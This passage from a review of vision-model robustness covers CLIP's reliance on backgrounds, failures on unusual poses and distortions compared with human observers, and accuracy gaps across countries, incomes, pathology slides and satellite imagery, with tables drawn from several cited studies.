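The first three models have the same training data but increase in size. As they get larger, their drop on CounterAnimal shrinks by a third, but part of this improvement reflects better recognition in general. Among the ImageNet-trained models, too, the drop shrinks from 20.3 points for AlexNet to 7.7 for the much more accurate ConvNeXt-L. Wang and colleagues report that larger CLIP models also have higher effective robustness. On COVAR, however, the largest model is only slightly more accurate, and the share of its errors caused by backgrounds is no lower.

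More data of the same kind made little difference. A ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M dropped by 17.6 points on CounterAnimal, compared with 16.0 for one trained on the much larger LAION-2B. Models trained on filtered data had much smaller drops. Agarwal and colleagues also credit curated data with reducing reliance on backgrounds, but their results are mixed. Among models with the smaller ViT-B/32 design, backgrounds caused 23.6% of the DataComp model's errors and 14.0% of those made by OpenAI's.

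Object size mattered more than any of these differences. When Agarwal and colleagues shrank the objects in the images, the accuracy of the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B fell from 59.7% to 30.1%, and the share of its errors driven by the background rose from 16.9% to 35.5%. This fits the bear example, since a small object provides weaker evidence of its class.

### Whether captions protect against misleading backgrounds

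Xue and colleagues had calculated that training with captions can limit the harm from a misleading background. Wang and colleagues use a similar model but let the background signal be stronger than the animal's. Let μ be the strength of the background signal when the animal's is 1, p the share of training images in which the background matches the class, and σ² the variance of the animal feature. When the background is misleading, the average score for the correct class is

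σ² + 2 − 2μp.

If σ is 1 and p is close to 1, the average score is 3 − 2μ. The standard deviation is about 2 if the background feature hardly varies. Setting μ = 1 gives the 69% accuracy in Xue and colleagues' example. With μ = 2, the average score is −1 and accuracy falls to 31%. In this model, the protection from captions disappears when the background signal is strong enough.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on a dataset in which most images of a class had the same background colour. Fine-tuning with captions did not produce a clearly more robust model than ordinary fine-tuning, even when the captions named the colour.

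### Ambiguous words and text in images

Zero-shot classification also adds errors caused by words. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) split CLIP's image representation into thousands of components, many of which respond to a recognizable pattern. They estimated how much each component contributes to the score for a class, then looked for images outside that class in which a component raised the score far more than usual.

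This search found more than 220 failures of four kinds:

- words with several meanings, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine;
- compound names, such as "Egyptian cat";
- text that appears in the image;
- incidental visual cues.

Text in images can mislead CLIP. The model is trained to match images with their captions, and words on a sign or package often recur in the caption, so reading them helps it find the right match. As a result, CLIP can match a picture to an object's name because the name is written in it, even if the object is absent.

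Dreyer and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors, measuring how often a true image of a class scores higher than a misleading one. Incidental visual cues misled zero-shot CLIP less, but it did significantly worse on ambiguous words and text in images. The comparison is not entirely even, because many of the misleading images came from searching for CLIP's own failures, while 50 of the visual cues were already known from ImageNet. Larger CLIP models did better throughout. Prompt phrases such as "an image of" helped with text in images but less with ambiguous words. Users can avoid that ambiguity by writing a fuller description.

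Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the vectors of a medical CLIP model to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and found that a red tint made it more likely to classify skin as harmless. Adding red to the images lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other images from 68.1% to 82.8%. When they randomly varied the red component during training, adding red lowered accuracy on melanomas by only about 5 points.

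### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models such as LLaVA connect an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a language model, so they could inherit its reliance on backgrounds. Wang and colleagues tested two of them on CounterAnimal, with 20 easily confused names as the possible answers for each class:

| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 48.0% | 39.7% | 8.3 points |
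| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.1% | 30.1% | 10.0 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 86.4% | 72.1% | 14.3 points |

The smaller drops do not show that the language models are more robust. LLaVA's accuracy on the hard photographs was 75% of its accuracy on the easy ones, compared with about 83% for both MiniGPT-4 and CLIP. The scoring method may also explain some of the low accuracy. Wang and colleagues used the animal name to which the language model assigned the highest probability as its answer, and accuracy fell when they changed the question. Both language models date from 2023, so these figures are weak evidence about the far more capable multimodal models of 2026.

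### How far web data reduced the reliance

Image models trained on web data still rely on backgrounds, though the problem has become smaller. CLIP is far more accurate than older ImageNet models on ObjectNet's varied backgrounds. On CounterAnimal, however, web-trained models have no consistent advantage over ImageNet models that are equally accurate in easy settings. Web data seems to have changed which backgrounds mislead models more than it has reduced their reliance on backgrounds.

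Larger models and better-filtered data reduce the loss in accuracy. The best CLIP model on CounterAnimal, a large one trained on filtered data, lost only 6.6 points, and backgrounds probably don't account for all of that. Much of the improvement may come from larger models and those trained on better data recognizing the animal better, so the background affects fewer of their predictions. If so, further scaling should help most with large, clear objects in unusual places, and least with small ones that are hard to identify without context.

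## Unusual poses and distorted images, compared with human observers

A photograph of a chair taken from directly below, or one obscured by digital noise, may not show enough for anyone to name the object. A model's low score on such pictures indicates a weakness only if people can still recognize the objects. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, trained people lost almost no accuracy, while models lost several points. Pictures with unusual poses or artificial distortions differ much more from ordinary photographs than that test set does, and models have improved a lot relative to people on both kinds since 2018.

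### Making the comparison fair

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, asked 90 people to choose among 16 everyday categories, such as chair, dog and airplane, because few people could learn 1,000 ImageNet classes for a short laboratory session. The networks still produced scores for all 1,000 classes, which the researchers converted into the same 16 categories.

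Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern called a mask. Most networks process a picture in one pass from input to output, while the brain also sends signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones. The short exposure and the mask limit this feedback, which makes the comparison more even, but Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that people might score higher with more time.

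The researchers tested people in a darkened room with a calibrated screen, rather than online, to control the timing, viewing distance and participants' eyesight. Several people saw the same pictures, which allowed comparisons image by image.

The choice of pictures can determine whether people or machines show the larger drop in recognition. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses a 2016 study that cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the step where people began to fail, the share who recognized the object fell by 0.71 on average, compared with 0.14 for computer vision algorithms on the same pictures. The 2016 researchers concluded that human vision uses features the algorithms lack. But when a later study used a machine's failures to select the crops, the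 network's drop was larger than people's.

Accuracy alone also cannot show whether two observers see alike, because they may fail on different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. Suppose that observers i and j have accuracies p_i and p_j. If their errors are unrelated, the expected share of images on which both are right or both are wrong is

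c_exp = p_i · p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j).

If c_obs is the share actually observed, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

κ equals 1 if both observers fail on exactly the same images, and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. Two observers who are each 80% accurate would agree on 68% of images by chance. If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. Two who are each 95% accurate and never fail on the same image still agree on 90% of images, but their κ is slightly below zero.

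Unequal accuracy lowers the maximum possible κ. On one set of silhouettes, people averaged 75% accuracy and networks 54%. At those accuracies, κ cannot exceed about 0.56, even if the network is right only on images that the person also gets right.

### Rotated vehicles and household objects

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 20 vehicles and 10 other street objects, giving each a random position, distance and rotation. Google's ImageNet-trained network Inception-v3 identified the median object correctly only 3.09% of the time. The rendering itself was not the cause, because the network was 83% accurate on common views of the same objects, compared with 77% on ImageNet photographs.

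That figure exaggerates the effect of rotation. The objects' distance from the camera also varied, and the network did much better with close ones. The study did not measure how many of the distant ones people could name. Random rotation also produces many views that a driver would rarely see, such as a bus from underneath. The network's sensitivity to small changes is more worrying. Rotating an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees from a pose the network recognized could cause an error.

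Alcorn and colleagues added misclassified poses of the 30 objects to the training data, but the retrained networks still did not generalize well to other objects of the same classes, such as school buses they had not been trained on. They thought that training on many more 3D objects might help, but they expected future models to benefit more from better use of three-dimensional information.

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tested networks on real objects. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk to photograph things in their homes. For each picture, a program randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. The worker's phone showed a box turning into the required position, and the worker lined the object up with it. Nearly 6,000 workers took 95,824 pictures. The researchers kept 50,000 of them,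 covering 313 kinds of object.

ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet. On these classes, the performance of six leading ImageNet-trained networks from 2012 to 2018 was lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, with a drop of 40% to 45%. Newer networks did better on both datasets, but the gap remained large.

The program chose the conditions at random, so the researchers could compare networks' results across rooms, angles and rotations. According to a review published by NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, performance recovered under the right combination of conditions. Lighting or some other uncontrolled difference is therefore unlikely to have caused most of the drop.

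*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) raised another possible cause. ImageNet networks learn mostly from pictures of individual objects, but Barbu and colleagues tested them on whole scenes. Testing them on the isolated object instead recovered about 10% to 15% of the lost performance, though the networks still did badly.

The controls are also less exact than the instructions, because workers could turn an object only to within about 20 degrees of the target, and some objects are harder than others to prop up in odd positions. All the objects are indoor items small enough to move.

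CLIP was later more than twice as accurate on ObjectNet as an ImageNet-trained network. ObjectNet varies both the rotation of objects and the rooms they appear in, so CLIP's overall score does not show whether it handles rotation better or mainly handles unfamiliar rooms better.

### What larger training sets changed

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, separated rotation from the other changes. They rendered 17 objects on two typical backgrounds and a plain grey one, rotating each object around one axis at a time. They chose objects that a ResNet-50 classified with over 90% accuracy when nearly upright. All 38 networks they tested lost accuracy on the unusual poses, by 29.5 points on average and 45.5 at worst.

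The smallest drop, 14.5 points, belonged to Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which had trained on 300 million images. Networks trained only on the standard ImageNet set clustered at the bottom, and those trained on the full ImageNet collection did better. But data was not the only factor:

- A much smaller network trained on the same 300 million images did no better than many networks with far less data.
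- SWAG, which trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, did not beat Noisy Student, possibly because Noisy Student's training included rotated and slanted copies of its pictures.
- CLIP models did worse than the size of their dataset would suggest. They were also the only ones with very large datasets that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet's classes.

The weaker networks did better when only the object rotated, in front of an upright scene, than when the whole picture rotated. The opposite was true of the best networks, and removing the natural backgrounds also raised their accuracy on the unusual poses. Abbas and Deny infer that the weaker networks used the upright scene to help identify the object, while the mismatch between object and scene caused errors in the best ones.

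When the researchers rotated objects around all three axes and also changed their size, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points from the usual poses. A simple rule predicted most of these results:

P(correct when rotated and resized) = P(correct when rotated) × P(correct when resized).

A network that recognizes 80% of rotated objects and 90% of resized ones should therefore recognize about 72% of objects with both changes. If the rule extended to five changes, and the network recognized 90% of images under each change alone, accuracy under all five would fall to 59%. The problem is milder than the 10^39 argument implies, because the network does not need examples of every combination, but errors still accumulate when unusual conditions occur together.

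Results on photographs were more favourable. Abbas and Deny tested networks on about 10,000 images from CO3D, a collection of videos filmed by people walking around everyday objects. Average accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2 pictures of the same classes. Four networks trained on very large datasets, two of them CLIP models, did nearly as well on CO3D as on ImageNetV2. CO3D omits many of the poses in the rendered test, because people who walk around a bench do not film it from below or turn it over. It may be closer to what cameras record in ordinary use.

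### People, vision networks and multimodal models on 51 objects

Abbas and Deny judged by eye that even the best network made mistakes people would avoid. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference by testing 24 people, five vision networks and seven vision-language models, which take both pictures and text.

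The researchers rendered 51 objects without backgrounds and asked each observer to choose between two names for each picture. The wrong name was usually one that Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 had ranked highly for that picture. Half of the observers saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150 milliseconds, with flickering noise shown afterward. All of them then saw the same pictures again without a time limit and took two seconds on average to answer.

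| Observer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| SWAG, the best of the five vision networks | 100% | 70.1% |
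| Average of the five vision networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy. An observer who recognized about a third of the pictures and guessed the rest would score 67%, so the vision networks did worse than their scores might suggest. The same networks scored between 91% and 100% on objects tilted by up to 10 degrees, so the use of synthetic images did not cause the low scores.

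The selection of pictures widened the gap between the networks and people but did not create it. EfficientNet had misclassified 45 of the 96 unusual poses, and for those the wrong option was EfficientNet's own mistaken answer. Networks tend to share errors, so these pictures were probably harder for the others too. But on the 51 unusual poses that EfficientNet had recognized, the five vision networks still averaged only 80%, while people were nearly perfect.

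Both Gemini models nearly matched people. The difference between Gemini 1.5 Flash and people with unlimited time was about one picture, too small to show that people were better. Ollikka and colleagues could not establish why Gemini did so well. Its training data may have included more rotated objects, or the test objects, which were available online. Vision-language models can also consider both names before answering, as people can, whereas the vision networks compared their scores for the two classes. But GPT-4 and Claude could do this too, and they did much worse.

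The researchers argue that scale alone seems insufficient, because SWAG lost 30 points despite being trained on 3.6 billion images. Gemini's result weakens this as a general claim. Google has published too little about Gemini's training for outsiders to tell whether more data, different data or a different design explains the result.

People's accuracy depended heavily on viewing time. At 40 milliseconds, they were about as accurate on unusual poses as the vision networks, and most of their improvement came within the next 100 milliseconds. Recognizing a rotated object may require feedback signals that a mask interrupts, or the brain may need longer to gather enough evidence from a difficult picture. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

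### Distortions before web-scale training data became common

Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 study tested 17 sets of altered pictures, which people could view for only 200 milliseconds each. Twelve sets varied the strength or type of a distortion, such as noise, low contrast or rotation. The other five contained sketches, silhouettes, outlines, pictures repainted in the style of an artwork, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

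Earlier networks had fallen far behind people on such images. The best of the 52 models in this study matched or exceeded people on most of the sets. Noisy Student exceeded people's overall accuracy by a large margin, and CLIP came close to it. Larger training datasets had the biggest effect. Standard networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images did better than a more advanced architecture trained on one million.

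The 2021 study compared models with people who saw each image only briefly, and Ollikka and colleagues later showed how much a brief view can understate human ability. They tested objects rotated in three dimensions, though, so their figures do not measure how much extra time would have helped people with noise or blur.

Another difficulty is that CLIP's training data may have included some of the same kinds of distortion. Geirhos and colleagues thought the data probably contained many grey or low-contrast images, but probably none like some of their stranger ones.

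### ImageNet-C and LAION-C

ImageNet-C, long the standard test of this kind, has the same problem. Its noise, blur and other corruptions were unfamiliar to a network trained on clean ImageNet pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained on web images have already seen such corruptions, since the web is full of blurred, noisy and badly compressed photographs. A model may therefore do well on ImageNet-C only because it trained on similar images, much as high accuracy on sketches partly reflects the sketches in LAION.

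They designed six distortions that should be very rare on the web, each at five levels of strength. To check how unfamiliar these were, they used three kinds of evidence:

1. They searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar pictures.
2. They tested the same models on both datasets with the same 16 categories. Accuracy levelled off on ImageNet-C but varied widely, and was lower on average, on LAION-C.
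3. They measured how far each test set lies from LAION with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), using the image vectors of a CLIP model. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C.

FID compares the averages of two sets of vectors, m₁ and m₂, and the matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ that record how the vectors vary:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The distance is zero if the averages and the patterns of variation are the same.

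Together, the three results make a reasonable case that LAION-C is much less familiar to the models than ImageNet-C, but they don't prove that its distortions are absent from the training data. Difficulty is a weak sign of unfamiliarity, because a distortion can also be hard when it hides most of the object. FID compares whole collections of images, so a few million glitched pictures among billions would hardly affect it.

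The table's two accuracy columns are for a large vision transformer trained on two billion LAION images and then on ImageNet. The first column gives its accuracy on LAION-C, and the second gives its accuracy after further training on more than 336,000 pictures with the same distortions. The last column compares the best person with the best of 58 models.

| Distortion | Effect on the picture | Before | After | Best person and best model |
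|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small tiles become other pictures of a similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% | Similar |
| Glitched | Strips and colours shift sideways, under horizontal lines | 69.8% | 96.8% | Similar |
| Vertical lines | The image becomes bent vertical line segments | 51.2% | 93.6% | Similar |
| Geometric shapes | Circles, squares and stars cover parts of the object | 64.4% | 89.8% | Model far ahead |
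| Stickers | Patches of other images cover parts of the object | 24.6% | 67.4% | Model far ahead |
| Luminance checkerboard | Neighbouring squares become lighter or darker | 88.2% | 97.8% | Model far ahead |

The human scores come from 19 students, who gave 11,400 answers. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to choose a category, and earned a bonus for high accuracy. Giving them that much time largely removes the main objection to the 2021 comparison. People still beat every model when the vertical-line distortion was strongest.

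Comparing the best person with the best model inflates the human score more than the model score. There were 30 combinations of distortion and strength, so each student gave about 20 answers per combination if the trials were spread evenly. If all 19 students had a true accuracy of 60%, the best of them would score around 80% on 20 pictures by luck alone. Each model's score is based on thousands of pictures and varies much less, so the models' lead is probably real.

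The comparison does favour models in another way. The distorted photographs come from ImageNet, and most of the models had been trained or fine-tuned on its classes. The objects, poses and style of photography were therefore familiar to them, and only the distortions were new.

After further training, the transformer's accuracy on vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, so it had originally missed much of the usable information in the distorted pictures. Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained model relied on cues people would not use. A model can therefore match people on an unfamiliar distortion and still do far worse than a model trained on that distortion.

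Li and colleagues also report that LAION-C was a significant challenge for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they tested on a smaller sample. Gemini's success with rotated objects did not extend to every kind of unusual image.

### Whether equal accuracy means similar vision

People and networks with similar accuracy often fail on different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann measured this with images that had the shape of one object and the texture of another:

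| Pair compared | Error consistency, κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The values for people are averages. Even people often disagree about which of these images are hard, so the right benchmark for a human-like model is about 0.33. CORnet-S has feedback connections and was designed to imitate the part of the primate brain that recognizes objects, but its errors resembled those of an ordinary network far more than those of people.

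Training on more data made models' errors more like people's in some cases. In the 2021 study, the errors that CLIP and a network trained on 940 million images made on sketches were almost as consistent with people's errors as one person's are with another's. More accurate models also made more human-like errors on silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and the shape-and-texture images. On the other twelve sets, models matched or exceeded people in accuracy without making more human-like errors. On LAION-C, error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same range as for the older models.

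Ollikka and colleagues found that people and vision networks made different mistakes even when people saw each image for only 40 milliseconds and were about as accurate as the networks. The networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while most people identified it correctly. Most people failed to recognize a jellyfish with an outline like a lampshade's, but the networks recognized it, possibly from the pattern on its surface. The researchers infer that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on detail, though they did not test this by varying structure and surface separately.

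Low error consistency is good evidence that two observers work differently, unless either is mostly guessing. High consistency is weaker evidence that they work alike, because different methods can give the same answers, as when two programs sort a list by different procedures.

A model that processes images differently from people is no worse for someone who only needs correct labels. It is harder to supervise, though, because people can't predict where it will fail from which images they find difficult themselves. Comparing a person's labels with the model's can still reveal mistakes by either. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found that networks of quite different designs tend to fail on the same images, so a second network is a less effective check than a person.

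### Prediction 4

Yuille and Liu were right that the networks of their time failed on rare viewpoints, and the weakness lasted well beyond 2018. Networks trained on hundreds of millions of images lost less accuracy than earlier ones, but still a good deal. However, their prediction about what models trained on datasets can do no longer holds for single objects on plain backgrounds, where Gemini 1.5 was practically as accurate as people. That test had only two answer choices and kept the objects at a normal size. No model in Abbas and Deny's study, which predates Gemini, withstood rotation and resizing together.

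In 2024, the prediction held as a warning about any particular model. The other five vision-language models in the comparison all scored above 90% on upright poses but lost between 14 and 46 points on unusual ones. Those models are now two years old, so their failures are weak evidence about the multimodal models of 2026, which need their own tests.

Viewpoint remained difficult for longer than noise or blur, perhaps partly because new views are harder to add to training data. Software can distort any photograph in seconds, but a single photograph does not show the far side of the object. Unless developers render objects in three dimensions, the training data includes only the unusual views that people choose to photograph.

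## Geographic, medical, satellite and robotic data

People photograph some places much more than others, so a model trained on web pictures may do well on the shifted ImageNet sets and still fail on images from poor households or hospital laboratories. Researchers have tested this with photographs from homes around the world, tissue slides, satellite images and robots.

### Household objects across countries

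In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models, including ImageNet-trained networks and CLIP models, on two collections of pictures of household objects. Dollar Street contains about 38,000 pictures from 54 countries, and GeoDE contains about 61,000 from six regions. The people who took the pictures also labelled them.

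The researchers matched these labels to ImageNet's categories. They then fitted a line for each test set to the models' accuracies, using ordinary percentages. The slope is the number of percentage points gained on that test set for each point gained on ImageNet.

| Test set | Slope | Total improvement across the models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 0.53 | 18.9 points | 0.93 |
| ImageNetV2 | 1.18 | 37.7 points | 0.99 |
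| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.37 | 63.0 points | 0.75 |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 | 51.8 points | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.50 | 73.4 points | 0.74 |

The slopes for ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are probably steep partly because CLIP's training data contains many renditions. ImageNetV2 is a fairer comparison because it contains ordinary photographs, and accuracy on it still rose 2.2 times as fast as on Dollar Street. Progress on ImageNet carried over to household objects, but much less than it did to the standard test sets.

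The accuracy gap between regions also did not close as models improved. Models did best on European pictures and worst on African ones. The difference averaged 14.5 points for ResNets and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model on Dollar Street, compared with 5.0 and 6.5 points on GeoDE. The Dollar Street gap more than tripled from the least accurate models to the best, because accuracy rose almost twice as fast on European pictures as on African ones.

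The tripling overstates the deterioration, since a model that recognizes very little anywhere cannot have a large gap. If the two regions always differ by 0.7 on the logit scale, a model that recognizes 5% of the African pictures will recognize about 10% of the European ones, while a model that recognizes 40% will recognize 57%. The gap grows from 5 to 17 points even though the shift is no harder for the better model. The results are good evidence that progress had not removed the disparity, but weaker evidence that newer models handle the shift worse.

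Larger models and training sets did not reduce the gap either, though the results were too uncertain to establish a trend. Most robustness techniques slightly reduced it on one collection and increased it on the other. *DataComp* (2023) reports results somewhat more favorable to web data. Its CLIP models had a smaller worst-group gap on Dollar Street than an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, but they did worse than a model fine-tuned on Dollar Street.

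Richards and colleagues also found that training on Dollar Street helped greatly. They retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained vision transformer on part of the collection:

| | Dollar Street accuracy | Dollar Street regional gap | GeoDE accuracy | GeoDE regional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 23.5% | 17.1 points | 65.4% | 4.9 points |
| After retraining | 76.8% | 5.5 points | 77.0% | 1.6 points |

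The rest of the network did not change, so its representations must already have contained much of the information needed to recognize these objects. Some of the gain on Dollar Street may come from learning that collection's labeling conventions. This explanation works less well for GeoDE, which has different classes and supplied no training images.

### Newer models and the income gap

Dollar Street also records each household's income, which ranges from about $27 to $19,671 a month after adjustment for local prices. *SigLIP 2* (2025), which describes a newer family of caption-trained models, reports the largest difference in accuracy between income levels. These are the results for three of its models:

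| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Dollar Street | Income gap on Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, 256 pixels | 79.1% | 74.5% | 54.2% | 29.7 points |
| So400m/16, 256 pixels | 83.4% | 84.8% | 55.8% | 28.4 points |
| ViT-g/16, 384 pixels | 85.0% | 88.0% | 57.2% | 28.3 points |

From the first model to the last, accuracy rose by 13.5 points on ObjectNet but only 3.0 on Dollar Street, and the income gap hardly changed. The developers had added multilingual training data to increase cultural diversity, but they found little or no improvement over the original SigLIP models in the gaps between income groups and between regions.

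All three models exceeded 93% on GeoDE, so a test that compares only world regions can miss most of the problem. *DataComp* points out that Dollar Street includes homes with no Internet access. People in such homes probably upload few pictures of their belongings, and a larger crawl cannot collect pictures that nobody has uploaded.

The experiment with 100 billion image-text pairs supports this explanation. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* reports these income gaps on Dollar Street, in percentage points:

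| Model size | 1 billion distinct pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Large | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Huge | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |

Only the smallest model improved steadily. The paper concludes that more data reduces disparities, but that conclusion fits the GeoDE results better, where all three models had a slightly smaller regional gap with 100 billion pairs than with one billion. The same increase in data clearly helped the largest model identify where a Dollar Street photograph was taken, but it did not make the model's accuracy in naming household objects more even.

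Filters that improve ImageNet accuracy can discard some of the rare pictures in a huge web crawl. When the researchers used a CLIP model to select five billion pairs from the raw web data, models trained on the selection did better on standard Western-centric tests but worse on culturally diverse ones. A second filter, trained on the raw multilingual data, also reduced performance on the diverse tests.

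### Whether the labels cause the gap

Some predictions counted as errors on Dollar Street may be correct. The dataset files pictures under topics, so a straw mat that someone sleeps on is labelled "bed", and charcoal used for cleaning teeth is labelled "toothpaste". A model that predicts "charcoal" is marked wrong even though it has identified the object correctly. Such mismatches could lower scores most for poorer households, which more often use something other than the standard product.

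In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) relabelled the pictures to measure this effect. One language model described each topic's function, such as "provides a place to sleep". Other models described each picture and extracted the name of the object serving that function. By GPT-4o's count, the object did not match the original topic in an average of 38% of pictures per topic.

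Replacing topic labels with descriptions of function reduced CLIP's gap between high and low incomes by a median of 6 points. This suggests that labelling causes part of the income gap, but the 6 points cannot be subtracted from the 28 to 33 points in the other studies, which measured the gap differently. The 38% is also uncertain, because it includes any mistakes by the models that named the objects. Participants from seven countries approved 90% of the function descriptions, but they did not check every object name.

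Standard datasets also lack classes for many of the rarer objects. Nwatu and colleagues checked the class lists of other datasets for the 100 least frequent objects in their relabelled collection, such as the calabash and the earthen pot. ImageNet's 1,000 classes included eight, and Open Images, with almost 20,000 classes, included 61. Benchmark scores don't measure whether a model can recognize objects that are missing from the benchmark's class list.

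### WILDS and the pathology models

The WILDS benchmark collects distribution shifts from several applications. Miller and colleagues used its Camelyon17 tissue slides, satellite images and wildlife photographs in their experiments, and found that pretraining on ImageNet had no consistent effect across the three.

Pathology now has large models pretrained on tissue images instead of general web pictures. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve of these models with two ImageNet-style ResNets. They kept each network fixed and trained a linear classifier on its representations to detect cancer in small tissue patches from four datasets.

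They measured performance with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen cancerous patch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. For each of eleven kinds of alteration, a program searched for the most harmful version within a set limit, then repeated the search with wider limits. If τ runs from 0 for the narrowest limit to 1 for the widest, the robustness score is

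PPI = ∫₀¹ AUC(τ) dτ,

the average AUC over all the limits.

| Kind of alteration | Examples | Typical PPI |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Noise, brightness, compression | 0.4–0.6 |
| Stain and colour | Different strengths and mixtures of dye | 0.6–0.75 |
| Geometry and structure | Blur, rotation, cropping, zoom | 0.8–1.0 |

Scores can fall below 0.5 because the search selects alterations that mislead the classifier. Like other worst-case tests, this one does not estimate how often slides from a working laboratory would cause such failures.

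Yuille and Liu expected predictable anatomy to make medical images easy. Small patches of tissue don't test this directly, but the pathology models coped well with rotation and cropping and much less well with changes in colour and pixel values. Predictable anatomy does not prevent errors caused by another laboratory's dyes or scanner.

### Size and variety in pathology models

The pathology models were more robust than the ResNets, but size explained little of the difference among models. The correlation between parameter count and average PPI ranged from 0.15 to 0.55 across datasets. Performance improved somewhat up to about 300 to 600 million parameters, then levelled off. The three models with more than a billion parameters did no better than the best mid-sized ones.

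With only 14 networks, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so size could still have a moderate benefit. But these results are evidence against the idea that a developer can make a pathology model reliable just by enlarging it.

Yajnik and colleagues credit the diversity of the pretraining data and the design of the networks. This is plausible, given the controlled experiments on CLIP, but their comparison cannot establish it. They used finished models that differ in data, architecture and training method, and never varied image diversity alone. The ResNets are also much smaller and older in design than most of the pathology models, so their lower scores may not come from a lack of tissue images.

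A second test made the training and test patches less alike. The researchers used a network's representations to group each class into five clusters of similar images, then put each whole cluster into either the training or the test set. Compared with a random split, AUC fell by an average of 0.02 on one dataset and 0.23 on another. The better pathology models lost about 0.07 on average across the datasets, while some of the ResNets and earlier pathology models lost as much as 0.36.

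Part of the 0.23 comes from an inflated score on the random split, because patches from the same patient or slide in the PanNuke dataset could appear in both the training and test sets. The clusters may also separate types of tissue instead of hospitals. The test shows that random splits can hide large failures, but a hospital would still need to test a model on slides from its own laboratory to know how it will perform there.

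### Confidence in satellite classifiers

A model that loses accuracy can still be useful if its confidence falls too, because an analyst can then check the doubtful cases. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the images where its confidence is 80%. *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models and Their Sensitivity to Distribution Shifts* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models of satellite and aerial images remain calibrated when conditions worsen.

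The study compared 16 fixed image encoders on four classification datasets and five segmentation datasets, which require a model to label every pixel. Eight encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven had learned from general images, and one used untrained random filters. Software simulated three kinds of disturbance, including cloud, at increasing severity.

On clean images, the two groups of pretrained encoders were about equally accurate and equally well calibrated. Satellite pretraining made accuracy no more stable under the disturbances, and it made overconfidence worse. On the two datasets where every encoder received the same three colour channels, the expected calibration errors were:

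| Pretraining | Clean images | Third level of cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 0.023 | 0.44 |
| General images | 0.024 | 0.25 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. A value of 0.44 means an average gap of 44 percentage points, as when a model is 90% confident but right 46% of the time.

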